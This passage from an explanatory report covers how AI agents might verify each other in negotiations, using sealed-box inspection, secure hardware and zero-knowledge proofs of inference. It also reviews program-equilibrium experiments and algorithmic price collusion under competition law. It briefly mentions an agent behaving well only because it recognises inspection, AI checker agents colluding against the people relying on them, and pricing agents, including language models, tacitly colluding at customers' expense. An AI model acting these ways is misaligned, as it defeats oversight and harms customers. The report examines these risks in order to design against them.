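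The experiment doesn't show that people would tell a mediator their price limits before a price is set. Yang and Nyarko cite work showing that adding a mediator doesn't by itself give self-interested parties a reason to disclose.

### Copies that negotiate in a sealed box

Agents could do without a mediator if they could inspect each other safely. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each agent put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies can read each other's full code but can't act outside the box. They work out what each agent's device would disclose and do, and report only those results. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. Inside the box, country 2's copy could reveal the weak point, but country 1 itself would learn only that country 2 is strong and has accepted the split.

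A similar arrangement could help inventors sell ideas. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes a deadlock in which investors won't pay for an idea until they know what it is, and inventors won't reveal it until they are paid. An investor who knows the idea could use it without paying.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents negotiate for an inventor and an investor inside protected hardware, which releases the agreement if they reach one and nothing otherwise. In their model, the inventor's agent can safely disclose the whole idea, because the investor learns nothing if the deal fails. If the idea is worth more than the hardware can fully protect, disclosing part of it is still better than disclosing nothing. A cap on what the investor's agent may pay and a minimum on what the inventor's agent may accept preserve most of the gain when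 the agents make mistakes.

Because attacks such as TEE.fail require physical access to the server, neither side should own the machine.

Secure multi-party computation could replace the hardware for small calculations, such as checking whether two price limits overlap. It keeps the inputs secret but does not check that they are true, so an agent could still enter a false limit.

### Proofs about a hidden model

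A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To use one, an agent's owner first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that in practice no other weights could match. The owner can then prove that the model with this fingerprint produced a particular reply, while keeping the weights secret.

These proofs have become practical for much larger models. According to Solberg's *Sable* (2026), a 2024 system, zkLLM, took up to fifteen minutes per answer for models with up to 13 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick. That model has about 401 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion of them for any one token. Solberg's own system, Sable, handles longer texts and models of about 32 billion weights, but does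 not keep the weights secret.

| System | Largest model | Weights stay secret | Proving time on one graphics processor | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | Yes | 388 seconds per answer for a model of 7 billion weights | 0.18 MB |
| Sable | About 32 billion | No | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB |
| FlashProve | 401 billion | Yes | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 texts | 18.8 MB |

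The zkLLM figures for the smaller model come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, which would be a small expense in a sale like the laptop's. FlashProve needs 70 to 95 times as much computation as running the model normally, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. A batch of 24 texts also takes nearly four minutes to prove, so it would be easier for agents to prove only their final offers than every message.

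The systems differ in how much of a reply they check. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token. An optional setting checks every token, but less strictly. It doesn't cover random sampling, and it accepts a truncated reply as complete, which could matter if the missing words were a condition on an offer. Sable checks the whole reply, including where it stops. It also checks that the model followed a random seed the owner didn't choose, so an agent couldn't pick a convenient action and claim it was random.

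Repeated proofs can gradually leak private information. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs like Sable's would leak a secret model's weights. FlashProve can safely use one fingerprint for at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that removes this limit by hiding every value that depends on the weights.

Proofs can be much faster if the owner reveals a little. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* checks only some of the paths through the network. It takes milliseconds on the model that took zkLLM 388 seconds, but each proof reveals the weights along a path to the verifier.

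An owner might also want to prove how a model was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents zero-knowledge proofs of training for models with up to 13 billion weights. For a 512-token test, proving took 16 seconds for the smallest model and 131 seconds for the largest. Creating the largest model's fingerprint took about another half hour.

These proofs show which model produced a reply, but not that the agent will keep a promise. A seller that can't see the buyer's prompt also needs a proof that the prompt contains no order to break the deal. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing zero-knowledge systems for language models cover only the model's own calculation. A dishonest provider could still invent the results of a web search or another tool and so steer what the agent does next.

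### Is the inspected copy the real agent?

As with simulation, the other side could supply a fake copy or change the agent after the inspection. Proofs about models partly address this. If the copies in the box compute each other's fingerprints, each agent can demand that every later offer come with a proof that it was made by a model with the same fingerprint. This would catch a swapped model, but not a genuine copy that behaves well because it recognises the inspection. To catch that, the inspectors would have to understand the copy's code or weights as well as watch what it does.

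The owner might also act through some other system. Country 1 could bind its negotiating agent never to attack, then order a second agent that nobody has inspected to attack instead. The promise can be relied on only if the inspected agent alone controls the relevant action, or if country 1 would lose something valuable by breaking it. For a sale, a third party could hold the money and release it only on the inspected agent's instruction, but a similar arrangement would be much harder to make for an army.

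A neutral company hosting both agents could confirm that the inspected copies are the ones running. But the agents would then have to trust the company, which removes some of the appeal of doing without a mediator.

### Proving a strength without exposing a weakness

If country 2 could prove its strength without showing its weak point, it would not need conditional disclosure. The inspection would be an ordinary quality test, and the strong country could allow it without fear. Zero-knowledge proofs can prove a fact without revealing the data behind it, but only if a computer can calculate that fact from a file, such as whether a signed bank statement shows more than $1,000.

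Facts about an agent's goals or abilities are harder to separate from the rest of the agent. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that a neural network may not divide cleanly into modules, so proving one fact could require sharing all the weights and whatever weaknesses they contain. They suggest building agents in separate parts, with the strategy code open and the private information closed. For a language model, that could mean disclosing the weights and the general instructions while keeping the user's price limit in a separate, hidden part of the prompt. The seller could still try to infer the limit by running the weights with many different limits and comparing the results with the buyer's actual offers.

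When strong agents can safely prove their strength, weak agents also stop benefiting from a rival's doubt. If country 1 thinks there is a 60% chance that country 2 is strong, it offers 0.5 to avoid a war, and country 2 gets that share even if it is weak. Once such proof is possible, country 1 can infer that a silent country 2 is weak, and the weak country's share falls to 0.1.

### Whether agents will have these tools in time

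In 2023, DiGiovanni and Clifton called their model an idealised standard and said that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the abilities it requires. The 2026 proofs can tie a reply to a particular large model without revealing its weights, which is one of the missing parts. They don't show how to find a conditional commitment in a network's weights, or how to check that one network's commitment is compatible with another's.

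*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents may implement commitments in incompatible ways. DiGiovanni and Clifton similarly warn that agents from different companies may be unable to verify each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate in advance, and that a developer gains little from adopting a standard no rival uses. Agents might also lock in threats or demands before a shared standard exists, and verification would then only confirm that their commitments conflict.

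As long as few agents have such tools, an agent can refuse to disclose without seeming to have something to hide. If most agents could easily prove facts about themselves, the rest would lose more by staying opaque, as the silent sellers did, even if they had good reasons.

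## Degrees of mutual transparency and the effect on outsiders

An agent's policy can also be partly transparent. Duclaux and colleagues model two programs that each have partial information about the other's policy.

### Programs that partly know each other

In the model, each program receives a belief about its opponent, which gives a probability to every program the opponent might have submitted. A transparency map, τ, determines the belief:

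τ: Σ → Δ(Σ)

Here Σ is the set of allowed programs, and Δ(Σ) is the set of probability distributions over them. If Fund 1 submits program π, Fund 2's program receives the belief τ(π). If τ(π) puts all the probability on π, it identifies Fund 1's program exactly, as in Tennenholtz's game. If τ(π) is the same for every π, it gives no information about which program Fund 1 submitted.

Each program also has a caution level, α. It cooperates if it assigns a probability of at least α to facing an opponent that it would cooperate with if it were sure which opponent it faced.

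Suppose the two charitable funds can each submit either a program that always defects or a conditional program that cooperates only with copies of itself. Each program assigns probability a to the program the other fund actually submitted and 1 − a to the alternative. The conditional program's caution level is 0.8.

If a is 0.9, two conditional programs each calculate a 90% chance of facing a copy, so they cooperate and each fund gets 4. If Fund 1 switches to the defector, Fund 2's program calculates only a 10% chance of facing a copy and defects, so Fund 1 gets 3. Cooperation is therefore stable. If a is 0.7, the calculated chance of facing a copy is too low for the conditional programs to cooperate, and each fund gets 3.

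Too little caution also prevents stable cooperation. With a at 0.7 and a caution level of 0.2, Fund 2's program cooperates even with the defector, because it assigns a 30% chance to facing a copy. Fund 1 would then get 5 by switching to the defector.

Duclaux and colleagues measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes, from 0 to 1. With two equally likely programs, transparency is t = 1 − H(a), where H is the uncertainty measure from the example of the two suppliers.

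| Caution level | Lowest a that makes cooperation stable | Transparency level t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Information about a program helps only if it reveals something about what the program will do. Suppose each fund can see which company wrote the other's program, but every company sells both a cooperative and a defecting version. Fund 1 could then swap versions without Fund 2 noticing. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always make such a swap, programs that don't randomise can reach only equilibria of the original game, which for the funds means mutual defection.

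This kind of swap can remain possible if the weights are public but the prompt is hidden. It can also remain possible after testing, because an agent can behave differently in any situation the tests didn't cover.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

The researchers then ran experiments with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets −1. They included eight programs:

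- **CooperateBot** always cooperates.
- **DefectBot** always defects.
- **TitForTatBot** does whatever its opponent would do to CooperateBot.
- **DBot** does the opposite of what its opponent would do to DefectBot.
- **OBot** cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- **EBot** defects if its opponent would cooperate with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that imitates its opponent.
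- **DupocBot** is the program from the first section that cooperates only if it can prove its opponent will.
- **CupodBot** cooperates unless it can prove its opponent will defect.

With full transparency, there are three groups of equilibria. Both sides always cooperate in the first, cooperate 61% of the time in the second, and never cooperate in the third. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use DupocBot at least one time in nine. This stops either player from gaining by switching to a program that exploits cooperators.

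To see which equilibrium would emerge, the researchers simulated populations in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than average become more common. All 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived alongside DupocBot.

The researchers next made the programs' beliefs about their opponent vaguer in two ways. Behavioural signals spread probability towards programs that act like the real opponent, and code signals spread it towards programs with similar code. The table shows the lowest transparency level at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

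| Caution level | Behavioural signals | Code signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above these levels, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals. In those ranges, the mix of programs kept cycling, and both sides cooperated about 20% of the time.

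These thresholds depend on how the programs use their beliefs. Under both kinds of signal, a program assigns the highest probability to its real opponent whenever transparency is above zero. A program that acted on its top guess would therefore always identify its opponent correctly, even at transparency levels where the cautious programs defect.

The experiments cover one game and a fixed set of simple programs. Duclaux and colleagues do not prove that more transparency always allows at least as much cooperation. Two of the pairings depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be. If the answer is the opposite of what the main experiments assume, cooperation can appear at some low levels of transparency, disappear, and then return at higher ones.

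It is also unclear whether the thresholds would apply to language models. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that language models can write programs that analyse a rival's code and adapt to it, but a language model's own policy is much harder to analyse than a short program.

### When cooperation costs someone else

If the two funds cooperate, people elsewhere benefit from the extra money spent on fighting global warming, though the funds' own towns get dirtier streets. If the players are competing sellers, cooperation can lead to high prices, which are a Pareto improvement for the sellers but not for their customers.

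Suppose two sellers offer the same product. It costs each seller $10 to supply, and each can charge $15 or $18. Of 100 customers, 80 would pay up to $20 and 20 up to $16. Customers buy from the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices are equal.

| Prices | Each seller's profit | Customers' total gain | Everyone's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $15 | $250 | $420 | $920 |
| Both charge $18 | $320 | $160 | $800 |
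| One charges $15, the other $18 | $500 and $0 | $420 | $920 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma for the sellers. If neither can read the other's program, each does better by charging $15 whatever the other does. If their programs can read each other, each can charge $18 but switch to $15 if the other would undercut it. Together the sellers gain $140, but customers lose $260. The net loss of $120 arises because 20 customers stop buying.

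### Pricing algorithms that learn each other's rules

Sellers may not need to read each other's code to reach the higher price. *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) studies algorithms that set a seller's price according to its rival's current price. Because these algorithms react almost instantly, a seller can cheaply try each price and see how its rival responds. The seller then chooses the best algorithm against that rival and keeps it until its next chance to change it.

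Suppose both sellers in the example start by always charging $15. Seller B can switch to an algorithm that matches A's price. B loses nothing, because both still charge $15. When A next revises its algorithm, it discovers that B will match any price. A can earn $320 if both charge $18 or $250 if both charge $15, and undercutting B would help only briefly. So A raises its price to $18 and starts matching B too. B can foresee this, so it has a reason to start matching.

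In *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2026) prove a more general result that allows many possible prices. Both sellers earn at least as much as under ordinary competition, and at least one eventually earns about half of a monopoly's profit or more. The proof assumes that each seller considers only its rival's current algorithm when it chooses a new one. If sellers can also consider the whole history and revise their algorithms often, many outcomes are possible, including competitive prices. Lamba and Zhuk consider the strategies behind those outcomes unrealistically complicated.

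In *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, Salcedo (2016) argued that algorithms "inevitably" lead to near-monopoly profits if competitors can discover them over time. Lamba and Zhuk point out that this result applies when sellers almost never revise their algorithms. Even a moderate version of that assumption would mean revising them about once every 20 years.

Experiments suggest that prices can rise even when sellers cannot see each other's policies. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) had people design pricing rules that competed for 50 rounds, without showing them their rivals' rules. Average prices were highest when the design screen offered a ready-made tit-for-tat rule. Language models that reasoned before answering often chose tit-for-tat and charged substantially more than people did, while models without reasoning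 charged low prices.

Similar algorithms can also weaken competition without reading each other. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models two firms that predict what each customer will pay. In this model, customers are always worse off when the firms' predictions are more closely correlated. In the simulated markets of *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), sellers that all used Gemini left customers worse off than a cartel would have, while sellers using a fully mixed group of models left customers almost as well off as competition would have.

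More information does not always help sellers or hurt customers. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (Wang and Ye, 2026) simulated pricing algorithms that learned from experience while demand varied. The algorithms earned more with no information about demand than with full information when they gave a lot of weight to future profits, and less when they gave those profits little weight. Revealing low demand exactly while grouping high-demand cases together earned them more than full information.

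*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) simulated sellers that set prices and bid for advertising. The sellers' algorithms colluded only slightly more when they had more information about bids. In some of the markets, average prices were lower when many sellers used algorithms, which could benefit customers.

### What competition law covers

US law has been less clear about algorithms that learn to keep prices high than about firms that agree to do so. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) explains that, under the current but disputed interpretation, courts need evidence of an express agreement. Sethi (2026) argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that tacit collusion by algorithms should also count as an agreement, and that courts could tell firms to avoid such algorithms without controlling their prices.

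Sellers that share software face more legal risk. In July 2026 a US appeals court ruled that a claim against Atlantic City casino hotels and the maker of their pricing software was plausible and could proceed. According to 商傳媒's *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (2026), the guests who sued say that the software combined the hotels' private data on prices and occupancy, and that the hotels followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

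In the European Union, exchanging information can itself break the law. HSF Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023) explains that the test is whether the exchange reduces uncertainty in the market, and that elements of a firm's business strategy generally count as sensitive. Two rivals that showed each other their pricing code could therefore be at risk even if they never discussed a price. Publishing the code might not remove the risk, because public announcements can also infringe the rules, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new Horizontal Guidelines information exchange*. By contrast, Van Bael & Bellis (2023) say a firm may in principle use its own pricing tool with publicly available data.

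A regulator could inspect pricing algorithms without letting rivals see them, but *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* points out that reading a neural network's code or testing it does not fully reveal how it will behave. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) instead develops a statistical audit of the data an algorithm produces while in use.

### Deciding who should see an agent's policy

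The designer of a marketplace may therefore want sellers' agents to be transparent to a regulator but opaque to each other. Duclaux and colleagues have a similar concern about AI agents meant to check one another's work. If these agents know a lot about each other, they might cooperate against the people relying on the checks, so the designer might want to limit what they can learn about each other, even if the agents would prefer to know more.

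Agents can also choose too little transparency. Suppose making its program readable would cost each charitable fund the equivalent of 15,000 units. Cooperation would bring each fund only 10,000 units more than mutual defection, so both would keep their programs private. But if the extra climate spending were worth 50,000 units to people elsewhere, after allowing for the dirtier streets, readable programs would create a net gain of 40,000 units. A designer who counted the benefit to those people could justify paying the funds to open their programs.
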